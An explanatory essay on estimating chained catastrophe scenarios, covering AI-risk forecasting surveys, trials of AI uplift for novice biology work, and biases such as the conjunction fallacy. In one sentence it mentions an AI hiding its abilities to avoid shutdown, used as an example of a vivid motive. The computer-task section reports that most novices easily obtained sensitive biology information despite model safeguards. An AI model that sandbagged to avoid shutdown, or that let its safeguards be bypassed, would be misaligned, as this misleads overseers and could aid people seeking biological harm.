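No tournament has yet scored a forecast of a full scenario in which several technologies combine to cause a catastrophe, and there may never be enough such forecasts to score usefully. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) acknowledge in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that tournaments fit the subject badly, since feedback is slow and good short-term substitutes are hard to find. The Forecasting Research Institute looked for substitutes by asking 22 people, some concerned about AI and some sceptical, to find questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. The concerned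 group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%.

LEAP has collected some *conditional forecasts*, which are forecasts of an outcome that assume a stated event has happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked how likely AI was to cause, by 2100, a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert said 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The chain rule requires estimates of this kind. But if progress is slow, nobody will be able to score the forecasts that assumed rapid progress.

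The 10% applies only if AI progress is rapid. An overall probability of catastrophe would require multiplying it by the probability of rapid progress, then adding the corresponding results for other rates of progress. LEAP's original figure for rapid progress, 23%, is a poor choice for this calculation because the question asked people to predict how the panel would describe AI progress in 2030. Someone who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, might answer 25%. The blogger titotal describes the problem in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, and the institute revised its report after critics raised it.

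### Choosing and weighting forecasters for each link

If a link has a measured trend, forecasters should start from that trend, because individual participants in 2022 couldn't beat trend estimates. Forecasters should depart from the trend only for a specific reason, such as the heat that stopped chip clock speeds from rising. For a link without a trend, they can start from the hit rates for informational and physical technologies.

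The next step is to ask several people and take the median of their answers. They should each assume that the earlier links have happened, and answer separately before they discuss the link so that one confident person doesn't influence the others.

Experts and superforecasters deserve equal weight on most links, since their overall accuracy was similar. Experts may deserve twice the weight on links about what AI will be able to do. They gave the four AI results between 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did, which would justify two to four times the weight if those results are treated as a single piece of evidence. The low end of that range seems enough, because these results stand out for being surprising and the experts' optimism hurt them elsewhere.

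It would be a mistake to raise every new AI forecast by the size of the 2022 error. Forecasters have seen the same results and changed their minds, so an extra adjustment might correct for the same error twice. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, LEAP's superforecasters raised their estimates of AI's eventual impact about twice as much as its experts did.

The exact weights usually matter little. If experts give a link a probability of 0.5 and superforecasters give it 0.3, equal weights produce 0.40 and doubling the experts' weight produces 0.43. The method of combining the estimates matters much more when the groups are very far apart. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, but averaging the logarithms of the odds, another common method, gives 1.7%. No tournament result shows which method is better for a question like that, so the forecaster should calculate the joint probability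 once with each group's figure and report both results.

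## Estimating links that depend on AI, with biology as the tested case

Many stacked claims include a link in which AI speeds up another technology. A scenario might assume that AI systems develop a much lighter power source by 2035, or that they help untrained people do advanced biology. Past hit rates are not enough to estimate such a link, because they come from decades in which AI did very little research. Forecasts of AI's abilities aren't enough either, since an AI system could design an excellent battery that nobody has the time or equipment to test.

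The link therefore needs its own estimate, which assumes AI has already reached the level the scenario requires. Biology is the best field for learning how to make such an estimate, because researchers there have collected conditional forecasts about AI and then tested part of the same question in a laboratory.

### Why AI speeds up some steps more than others

Suppose the power source would take twelve years to develop without AI: four for design and eight for building and testing. If AI makes the design work four times as fast, the project takes nine years, which is only a third faster overall. A project that began in 2026 would finish in 2035 instead of 2038. Even if design took no time, the eight years of building and testing would remain.

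In general, if AI makes a fraction f of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest alone:

Overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. It assumes that the stages happen one after another and that the amount of testing stays the same. AI might also reduce the amount of testing needed, because better designs mean fewer failed prototypes. A forecaster should estimate that effect separately.

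Many scientists describe a bottleneck of this kind. For *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. They put most of that time back into research. But Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% of them said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as physical experiments, and 41% had a longer backlog of untested hypotheses. Among the scientists who save time with AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output.

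How much work checking takes depends on the field. Codreanu told Hall that formal rules are enough to check a mathematical proof, whereas somebody has to test a predicted protein function in a living system. The survey is limited because it recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users, and because people can misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

AI companies' records of how scientists use their models support the same conclusion. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers 207,000 research sessions. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), scientists hardly used the model for the tasks that suit it least, including most physical tasks. The researchers also estimated how much AI could increase scientific output. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports estimates of about two times in computational fields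 with current technology and up to 16 times in the most favourable scenario, with laboratory work limiting the gains in biology and chemistry. These figures come from scenarios built on assumptions and are not forecasts.

In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's scientific messages to ChatGPT. Even so, 98% of the scientists who answered their survey expected AI to speed up discovery in their field.

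An experiment gives better evidence than a survey. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 400 randomly chosen social scientists were given access to an AI coding agent. Over the next six months, they began 14% more empirical projects than the control group but submitted or posted no more papers. Six months is a short time to finish a paper, so the extra projects may still produce some. The result still shows that physical experiments aren't the only bottleneck, since most social scientists have no laboratory.

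### Asking for a conditional forecast

A conditional forecast needs a condition, an outcome and a date for each. For the power source, the question could be "If an AI system can design working battery prototypes without human help by 2029, how likely is it that a company will sell a power source half as heavy as today's by 2035?"

The forecaster should answer two more questions at the same time. One is how likely the outcome is if the condition *doesn't* hold, and the other is how likely the condition is. The three answers determine the overall probability:

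P(outcome) = P(condition) × P(outcome given the condition) + P(no condition) × P(outcome given no condition)

Suppose the forecaster gives the condition a probability of 0.6, and gives the outcome 0.5 if the condition holds and 0.2 if it doesn't. The overall probability of the outcome is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.38. If the same forecaster had earlier given the power source 0.6, at least one of the forecaster's four estimates has to change.

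A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome in the futures where the condition holds, which is easy to confuse with the condition's effect on the outcome. If AI systems can design batteries by 2029, investors have probably spent a great deal on AI, and some of that money may have gone into batteries too. The power source would then be more likely because of both the AI's design work and the extra investment. The chain rule uses the probability of a link given the earlier links, whatever the reasons for it, but a government that wants to know what restricting the AI systems would change has to separate the two.

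### Forecasts of AI and epidemics

The largest study of this kind in biology is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 paper *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Large language models (LLMs) are the AI systems behind chatbots. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters for the probability that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The participants then estimated that probability again, assuming each of 13 hypothetical levels of AI ability.

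The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, but at 1.5% if an AI system matched a top team of virologists in early 2026 on the Virology Capabilities Test, a written test of troubleshooting laboratory work. Some of the other abilities raised the estimate by a similar amount, and the generalist forecasters gave similar answers.

OpenAI's o3 model had matched the virologists by April 2025, although most participants expected AI to reach this level only after 2030. Forecasters made the same kind of error about AI in the 2022 tournament.

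The median expert's estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also stopped people from bypassing their models' safety rules and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to check customers and orders. According to these forecasts, the two measures together would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI added.

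That is a large effect for two measures, but it is an opinion, and it assumes the safeguards work as intended. The forecast may also not measure the effect of the safeguards themselves. Governments might be more likely to pass such a law after a frightening near miss, when the risk is high, or they might pass it because they are generally competent, which would also lower the risk in other ways.

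### Checking that the answers fit together

The 0.3% overall risk and the 1.5% risk if the condition is met together limit what a forecaster can believe about AI. The overall risk is the average of the risks with and without the condition, weighted by how likely each case is. If a forecaster gives the condition a 10% chance, it contributes 0.1 × 1.5% = 0.15% to the overall risk. The other 0.15% must come from the 90% of futures without the condition, so the risk in those futures is 0.15% / 0.9, or about 0.17%.

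The 10% here is an assumption, and other values give different results:

| Probability of the condition | Its contribution to the overall 0.3% | Implied risk without the condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.015% | 0.29% |
| 10% | 0.15% | 0.17% |
| 20% | 0.30% | 0% |
| 30% | 0.45% | Impossible |

Anyone who holds both estimates must therefore give the condition at most a 20% chance. That fits the participants' belief that AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. When AI matched them in 2025, a forecaster who had given these answers should have either raised the overall estimate to about 1.5% or explained why the conditional estimate was wrong.

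This check works for one person's answers but can fail for a group's medians. In the invented example below, each forecaster is perfectly consistent:

| Forecaster | Chance of the condition | Risk if it holds | Risk if it doesn't | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| B | 10% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.24% |
| C | 60% | 2% | 0.1% | 1.24% |
| Median | 50% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

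The first three medians imply an overall risk of 0.8%, but the median overall risk is 0.3%, because the medians in different columns come from different forecasters. An organiser should therefore run the check on each participant's answers and ask for corrections before taking medians.

A second check is to rank the conditions from weakest to strongest and see whether the estimates follow the same order. In the 2025 study, the median expert gave a higher risk if AI did well on a written test (1.5%) than if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a live virus (1.25%). The difference is small and may be chance, and neither condition strictly includes the other. But giving so many people the ability to make a virus should be much more alarming than a test score. The experts may have assumed that an AI system that did well on the test would also be very useful in a laboratory.

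### Testing novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether such AI systems are useful in a laboratory. The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. They worked alone on a set of tasks for eight weeks in summer 2025. Three core tasks represented the main steps in making a virus, using low-risk materials. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading AI models with some of their safety filters switched off.

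Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't show that AI made the novices worse.

The novices with AI did somewhat better on smaller measures. They had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. On one core task, growing cells, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it, and those with AI finished about six days earlier. Both groups still rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching somebody do them.

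After pooling results across all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing the core tasks by 1.32, with a 95% range from 0.69 to 2.35. AI could therefore have cut success by about a third, or more than doubled it. They had planned the trial expecting 19% of novices to succeed without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect, but only weak evidence against a modest one.

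The trial also gives a rare example of links that depend on each other. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, which ran the trial, lists success rates for the individual tasks. In the AI group, the rates for the three core tasks were 69%, 16% and 18%. Multiplying them gives about 2%, but 5.2% of the group completed all three. For the other group, multiplying gives about 1%, but 6.6% completed all three. Multiplication would therefore have put the AI group ahead, when the other group had the higher completion rate. People who succeeded at one task were more likely to succeed at the others, and participants had to pass one of the tasks before they could attempt another.

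### What forecasters expected from the trial

Before the results were known, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compare the predictions with the outcome:

| Group | Median forecast without AI | Median forecast with AI | Second divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
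| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The typical forecaster expected about twice as many successes as there were without AI, and five times as many as there were with it. The superforecasters were the most accurate and the virologists the least. The virologists know the most about the work, but they may have forgotten how hard it was to learn.

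The virologists did better in the last column. They expected AI to multiply success by about 1.3, close to the pooled estimate of 1.32. That could be luck, since there were only 17 of them and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Still, someone can be badly wrong about how difficult a task is and roughly right about how much a tool helps, so the two are worth asking about separately.

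These forecasters expected AI to help novices in the laboratory much more than it did. This is only one estimate of practical help, but it erred in the opposite direction from forecasts of test scores, which have tended to be too low. For example, people expected AI to take until the 2030s to match virologists on a written test, when it had already done so. A forecaster therefore can't correct for both errors by making every AI forecast higher or lower.

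### How the result changed the risk estimates

Parry and colleagues also asked about the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. The median estimate was 0.3% before the forecasters saw the trial's results. Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, and their median had fallen from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six of them had lowered their estimates, 30 had left them unchanged and nine had raised them.

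The forecasters disagreed widely around the median. In the first survey, a quarter of them gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high. The range was much narrower in the second survey, after they had seen the result and one another's forecasts. Some of that agreement may come from forecasters copying one another, which wouldn't make the estimate more accurate.

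The 0.3% estimate is much lower than the earlier study's 1.5%, even though AI had met the condition for the higher figure before this panel answered. The two studies asked different people about slightly different events. Parry and colleagues counted accidental as well as deliberate releases, and included outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage even if fewer than 100,000 people died. Adding the financial test can only make the event more likely, so it can't explain the lower estimate. More plausibly, the two panels had different views, or forecasters no longer thought a high test score meant much.

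The second explanation has some support, because the two panels nearly agreed about practical ability. The later panel also considered possible results of a repeat trial with newer models:

| Novices with AI who complete the core tasks | Median risk of a large outbreak in 2028 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

The 1.3% is close to the 1.25% that the earlier experts estimated for a scenario in which AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. The tasks differ, so the match may be partly accidental, but both panels thought widespread practical ability would make an epidemic about four times as likely.

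The risk in the table rises more slowly than the success rate, as it should, because the outcome also includes accidents in professional laboratories and attacks by people who already have the skills. A novice who can complete the core tasks would also have to want to cause an epidemic, obtain dangerous material and succeed at all the steps the trial left out.

### Tasks on a computer

AI gave novices much more help when the work was done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours allowed for some sets. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). Experts using only the internet had also attempted four of the sets, and the novices with AI beat them on three.

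The AI models often did better alone than with a novice. This suggests that the novices were not getting the most out of the models, and that people may get more help from the same models with practice. Nearly 90% of participants also reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The forecast that safeguards would bring the risk back to about 0.4% should therefore apply only to stronger safeguards than these.

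The 4.16 measures accuracy on problems, while the 1.32 measures the chance of finishing three hard tasks in eight weeks, with different people and different models. Still, the gap between them fits the earlier finding that forecasts are more accurate for informational than for physical technologies, and it is a good reason to give the planning and the hands-on work separate links. Using 4.16 for both would probably make the scenario look too likely.

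### What newer models might change

Most of the models in the laboratory trial dated from the first half of 2025, and newer ones have since made large advances in mathematics, programming and science. No full repeat of the trial with 2026 models appears to have been published.

The nearest substitute is a new analysis of the participants' conversations with the AI models, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans. It looked at one task that combined planning, which needs only a computer, with hands-on work. The participants' notebooks showed that only 29 people in the AI group had used a plan that could work, and 41% of them completed the task. The trial's original analysis had counted 56 people as having planned correctly, of whom only 12 (21%) completed the task, which made the hands-on work seem to be the main obstacle.

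Much of the failure therefore came from bad plans, and the AI models had often given wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. If all 60 people who got as far as choosing materials had used a good plan, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 would have completed the task, twice as many as did. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who found a good plan may also have been better at laboratory work. It also covers only one of the three core tasks.

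Other tests of newer models show that some planning is still hard for them. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real research projects and asked what the laboratory should do next. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although a one-sentence hint often showed that they had the necessary knowledge. The criteria come from what each laboratory decided, so an agent could lose marks for a different but equally sensible choice.

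Newer models give better advice, so a repeat of the trial would probably find a larger effect than 1.32, but nobody knows how much larger. Forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected 7% of novices with AI to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. They gave those estimates before the new analysis showed how much of the failure came from bad advice, and the estimates now look low.

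### Novices or experts?

Critics of the trial object that novices are the wrong people to study. People with training can ask an AI system better questions and notice wrong answers, so new abilities should help them first. If governments wait until AI can guide a complete beginner through the work, it may already have been helping more dangerous people for years. Some of the best-known attackers had training. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001 came from a scientist at a US Army laboratory.

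The main opposing argument is that non-experts far outnumber experts. A country with 300 million people and 200,000 holders of biology doctorates has about 1,500 non-experts for every expert. If people in both groups were equally likely to want to cause an epidemic, the experts would account for more of the risk only if each were over 1,500 times as likely to succeed. That is possible, because a beginner's chance of completing every step may be tiny. But then AI that raised beginners' chances even slightly could matter a great deal.

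There is little evidence to settle this. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices. Hong and colleagues found no sign that participants with more biology experience gained more from AI on the cell-growing task. But they had excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, so the trial could not show what AI does for trained people.

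Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, agrees that it tested only one kind of threat. In an essay for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, he calls for pilot studies of experts now. He acknowledges that these will be harder to run, because it is difficult to recruit enough experts and harder to define success when the work is new.

The objection is right about what the trial leaves out, but the result is still relevant to a scenario in which a lone beginner causes an epidemic, because that scenario depends directly on what beginners can do. A forecaster should treat a scenario about a trained group as another route and estimate it separately, since the 5.2% is nearly useless there.

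### Setting the estimate

The condition in the question should be as close as possible to what the scenario requires. "A quarter of novices complete the core tasks in a published trial" is a better condition than a test score, even though somebody has to pay for the trial. Test scores are cheaper and easy to judge, but the biology case shows that they may reveal little about practical work. They also stop being useful once most models do well. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many tasks in biology tests no longer provide any information, although some of the hardest still do.

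The forecaster can then split the link into computer work and physical work. The computer part can have a high probability if the scenario assumes advanced AI, since AI has already progressed faster than many forecasts predicted in this kind of work. The probability of the physical part should stay near its base rate unless there is direct evidence that AI helps in practice. For the novices in the trial, a reasonable estimate of the chance of completing the core tasks with 2026 models might be 5% to 15%. The lower end is the 2025 result, and the upper end allows for much better advice. This range is a judgement and covers only those tasks, not the other steps needed to cause an epidemic.

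These estimates go out of date quickly. METR notes that AI companies released four leading models while the trial was running. Righetti proposes a new trial about every six months, and reports that the first cost $1.9 million, about as much as some of the leading written tests. Until the next trial, a forecaster can write down in advance how different results would change the estimate, as Parry and colleagues asked their panel to do. A forecaster who would lower the estimate after a disappointing result also has to be willing to raise it after an impressive one.

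## Checking whether vivid detail has raised the estimate

Every link now has an estimate, but the forecaster may have made it after reading a detailed story about how the disaster would happen. Detail makes a story easier to imagine, so people often give it a higher probability. But adding a detail can't make the whole story more likely to come true. The forecaster therefore needs to check whether the story has raised any of the estimates.

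### An experiment with professional forecasters

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) report an experiment with 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be completely suspend​ed, both in 1983.

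The first group's average was 0.14% and the second group's was 0.47%, more than three times as high. (These are geometric means, which suit answers that differ by large factors.) Two other questions gave similar results, one of them in a separate study of 245 students:

| Outcome | Added cause | Average without the cause | Average with it | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | Soviet invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% | Forecasters |
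| US oil consumption falls by 30% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% | Forecasters |
| Flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | Earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% | Students |

The two averages in each row can't both be right. Imagine 10,000 possible versions of 1983. The first group's estimate means that relations break down in 14 of them, and the second group's means that an invasion and a breakdown both happen in 47. But relations break down in every one of those 47, so the first number should be at least 47. This is true whether or not an invasion would cause a breakdown.

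Each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one version of the question, so none of them contradicted themselves. Tversky and Kahneman call this kind of difference between groups a "conjunction error". They keep "conjunction fallacy" for cases where people compare both statements and still rank the more detailed one as more likely.

### Why added details convince people

Many people judge a detailed claim to be more likely than a simpler claim it contains. In the best-known example, 142 students read about Linda, an outspoken 31-year-old who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. 85% of them thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. When other students read only that Linda was a 31-year-old woman, almost none made this mistake.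 Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people were judging how well each statement matched the description, and feminism matched it well.

A plausible motive can have the same effect. In another experiment, 171 students ranked possible findings of a police investigation into a businessman by likelihood. The share who ranked his having killed an employee above his being a drug addict was 23%, but it rose to 50% when the finding added that he killed the employee to stop him talking to the police. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive tends to raise the estimate if it explains the event, seems fairly likely and would not have come to mind immediately. A story in which an AI system hides its abilities to avoid being switched off might supply such a motive.

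Knowing the subject well doesn't prevent the error. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 hospital doctors to rank symptoms by how likely a patient was to have them. On average, 91% ranked an unusual symptom together with a typical one as more likely than the unusual symptom. Of the 62 doctors who answered a question about how they had read "the unusual symptom", 60 said they hadn't taken it to mean that symptom and no other, which could have excused their ranking. Training in statistics helped more. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the mistake when they rated both statements about Linda.

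These percentages do not show how common the error is in ordinary forecasting, because the problems were designed to produce it. However, Tversky and Kahneman point out that the error is only the visible part of a wider tendency to overestimate vivid stories. Someone can greatly overestimate the probability of such a story without rating it higher than the broader outcome, and then checking the estimates against the rules of probability will not reveal the mistake.

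### Tetlock's scenario exercises

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock tested an exercise that consultants sell to companies as a cure for overconfidence. Political experts imagined many futures in detail, including ways Canada might break up and paths Japan's economy might take.

The blog post *Mind Wide Open* summarises the results. Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158%. The experts also raised their probabilities for events that did not happen, so their forecasts became less accurate.

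The exercise did the most harm to specialists in the subject who were "foxes", Tetlock's name for open-minded people who draw on many ideas. Foxes usually predict better than "hedgehogs", who apply one big theory to everything, but here the hedgehogs' habit of dismissing strange possibilities protected them. Hedgehogs seem to treat the past the same way. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, Tetlock and Lebow (2001) found that experts strongly committed to a general theory were more likely to reject claims that history had nearly turned out differently.

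This is awkward for anyone studying AI risk, because an open-minded specialist is the obvious person to invite to a scenario workshop. These workshops can still help find missing links and other routes, but the organiser should collect participants' probabilities beforehand and treat any later increase as something to explain.

### Support theory

Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler offered an explanation for results like these in *Support Theory* (1994). According to the theory, people attach probabilities to *descriptions* of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. An outcome's judged probability rises when its broad description is replaced with a list of its parts, which is called *unpacking*, and falls when the alternatives are unpacked.

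Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, give the formula:

Judged probability of A = support for A / (support for A + support for the alternative)

Support is how strong a person thinks the evidence for a description is. A vague alternative such as "anything else" usually gets less support than its parts would if someone listed and judged them one by one.

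For example, suppose exactly one of four outcomes will happen, and the evidence gives each a support of 1. When people judge one outcome, the other three should have a combined support of 3, which gives the first a probability of 1/(1 + 3) = 25%. If people count only half the support for the other three because they are grouped into a vague alternative, that support falls to 1.5. Each outcome then gets a probability of 1/(1 + 1.5) = 40%, and the four add up to 160%.

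Physicians gave almost the same total in a study by Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*. They described a man of 67 with a heart attack to 52 physicians in Tel Aviv, each of whom estimated the probability of one outcome:

| Outcome | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives between one and ten years | 55% |
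| Lives more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

The problem disappeared when only two outcomes were possible. Medical students put the man's chance of dying in hospital at 21% and his chance of surviving at 78%, a total of 99%. Support theory predicts this, because "not dying" is just as specific as "surviving". But the prediction doesn't always hold. *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, by Idson, Krantz and colleagues, reports totals both above and below 100% for two outcomes, so a total below 100% also needs attention.

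Evidence that fits every outcome makes the problem worse. Koehler and colleagues told 115 people one course a student had taken and asked how likely the student was to be majoring in each of four social sciences. Only seven people gave probabilities that added up to 100% or less. The totals were higher for courses that social scientists typically take, such as statistics, than for courses like modern physics. News about AI could have a similar effect. A more capable model is evidence that attackers will get past a country's defences, but also that the defenders will stop them. Someone who judges the two outcomes on separate days might raise their estimates of both.

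### Inflated estimate or useful reminder?

A detail can rightly raise an estimate by reminding people of a cause they had missed. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 59 hospital doctors to diagnose a young woman with abdominal pain. One group saw two possible diagnoses and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" a probability of 50%. The other group saw the same list with three more diagnoses added, including appendicitis. They gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%, although together these covered the same possibilities as the first group's "none of the above". If the first group had forgotten appendicitis, the second group's answer was probably better. Forgetting can't explain the heart attack estimates, because no physician forgets that a patient might live for between one and ten years.

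The same defense works for the forecasters in Istanbul. Perhaps the first group never thought of Poland, so its 0.14% covered only other causes of a breakdown. If the second group's 0.47% was also right, the true probability of a breakdown from any cause was about 0.61%, more than four times the first group's answer. The experiment proves that at least one group was wrong, but not which one. The events of 1983 don't settle it either, because nobody expected a breakdown and none happened.

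To tell whether vivid detail has corrected an estimate or inflated it, the forecaster can first estimate the probability of the broad outcome again. If the detail revealed a new cause, that probability should rise too. A person who gives 0.47% to an invasion followed by a breakdown, but still gives 0.14% to a breakdown of any kind, has made an error, because the broad outcome includes the narrow one.

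Another useful check is to see which estimates fell. If Canada is more likely to break up than an expert had thought, it must be less likely to stay together, so a correction moves probability from one outcome to another. Tetlock's experts instead raised the total probability across the outcomes, which no new information could justify.

The size of the increase matters too, because a new cause can add no more than its own probability multiplied by the probability of the outcome given that cause. If a breakdown would follow an invasion half the time, an estimate of 0.47% for both events implies that an invasion has a probability of 0.94%. A forecaster can check that figure against other evidence, such as how often the Soviet Union had invaded its allies. An increase that passes these tests may still be too large, but people can then argue about the evidence for it.

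### Checks before and after reading the story

The easiest check is for the forecaster to write down, before reading the story, a probability for the broad outcome and a list of the causes considered. For a story about an AI-designed device, the broad outcome might be "any new device causes a disaster of this size by 2040". If the story then describes a cause already on the list and gives no new evidence for it, the estimate shouldn't change. A forecaster who has already read the story can ask someone who hasn't to write down the probability and the list.

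A larger project can have separate groups estimate the whole scenario and its parts, as Tversky and Kahneman did. This prevents people from adjusting one answer to fit another, but the groups have to be large. If people disagree as widely as Parry and colleagues' panel did about disease outbreaks, reliably detecting a threefold difference would take roughly 200 people per group. In a small team, each person should estimate the whole first and the parts a few days later. An AI system can estimate them in separate conversations, provided it cannot see its earlier answers.

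The next check is to describe the ways the scenario could fail in as much detail as the ways it could succeed. Tversky and Kahneman warn that stories bias people towards outcomes that need a series of likely steps and against outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways. The failure of a careful plan is usually of the second kind. If a story describes at length how attackers build a device and then says only that "the defences fail", the forecaster should list what could go wrong for the attackers, such as a faulty part, a suspicious supplier or a quarrel within the group. Redelmeier and colleagues similarly advise doctors to compare possibilities at the same level of detail. However, too long a list of failures can lead to the opposite error of making the scenario look almost impossible.

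Asking for numbers of cases also reduces the error. Tversky and Kahneman asked students about heart attacks among men in British Columbia, and counted how many of them thought that more men were both over 55 and had had a heart attack than had had a heart attack at all:

| Wording of the question | Students who made the error |
|---|---|
| Percentages | 65% |
| Percentages, after first estimating how many men were over 55 | 31% |
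| Numbers out of 100 men | 25% |
| Numbers out of 100 men, after first estimating how many were over 55 | 11% |

For a risk scenario, the question could be "Out of 1,000 possible futures, in how many does the device exist, and in how many of *those* do the defences fail?" The improvement may be smaller than in the table, because 100 men are easier to picture than 1,000 futures. Questions about the whole scenario and its parts must also use the same wording, because changing from percentages to odds can alter estimates of small risks enormously, as the 2022 tournament's public survey showed.

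Finally, the probabilities must be consistent with one another. A specific outcome can't be more probable than a broader one that includes it, and the probabilities of a complete list of mutually exclusive outcomes, including "none of these", must add up to 100%. *Better forecasting* describes how the project that trained the first superforecasters taught some participants this rule, in sessions that took less than an hour a year.

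### Repairing a set of estimates

Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether a large country will have a nationwide blackout lasting more than a week by the end of 2036. Thinking of natural disasters and equipment failures, the forecaster starts with 5%. A colleague then shares a gripping story in which attackers use AI to find flaws in the software that controls the electricity grid. Over the next few days, the forecaster gives a probability to each possible main cause of the first such blackout. All the numbers here are invented:

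| Outcome by the end of 2036 | First answers | First answers divided by 1.13 | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackout from an AI-aided cyberattack | 8% | 7% | 1% |
| Blackout from a natural disaster | 6% | 5% | 4% |
| Blackout from equipment failure | 3% | 3% | 1% |
| Blackout from any other attack | 3% | 3% | 0.5% |
| No such blackout | 93% | 82% | 93.5% |
| Total | 113% | 100% | 100% |

The forecaster's first answers break both rules. They add up to 113%, with 93% for "no such blackout" and 20% for the four causes together. The forecaster also gave the cyberattack alone a higher probability than the 5% they gave to a blackout of any kind.

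Dividing every answer by 1.13 brings the total to 100%, but it leaves the probability of a blackout at 18%. That is more than three times the original estimate, mostly because the forecaster judged each cause separately. An estimate can therefore be badly inflated even when all the answers add up to 100%.

A better method is to estimate each row again from the evidence. Suppose similar countries have had five such blackouts in 1,000 country-years (a country-year is one country observed for one year). Natural disasters caused four and equipment failure caused one. That is 0.5% a year, or about 5% over ten years, with 4% from natural disasters and 1% from equipment failure. The total matches the forecaster's first estimate, so the story had probably inflated the later answers for these two causes too.

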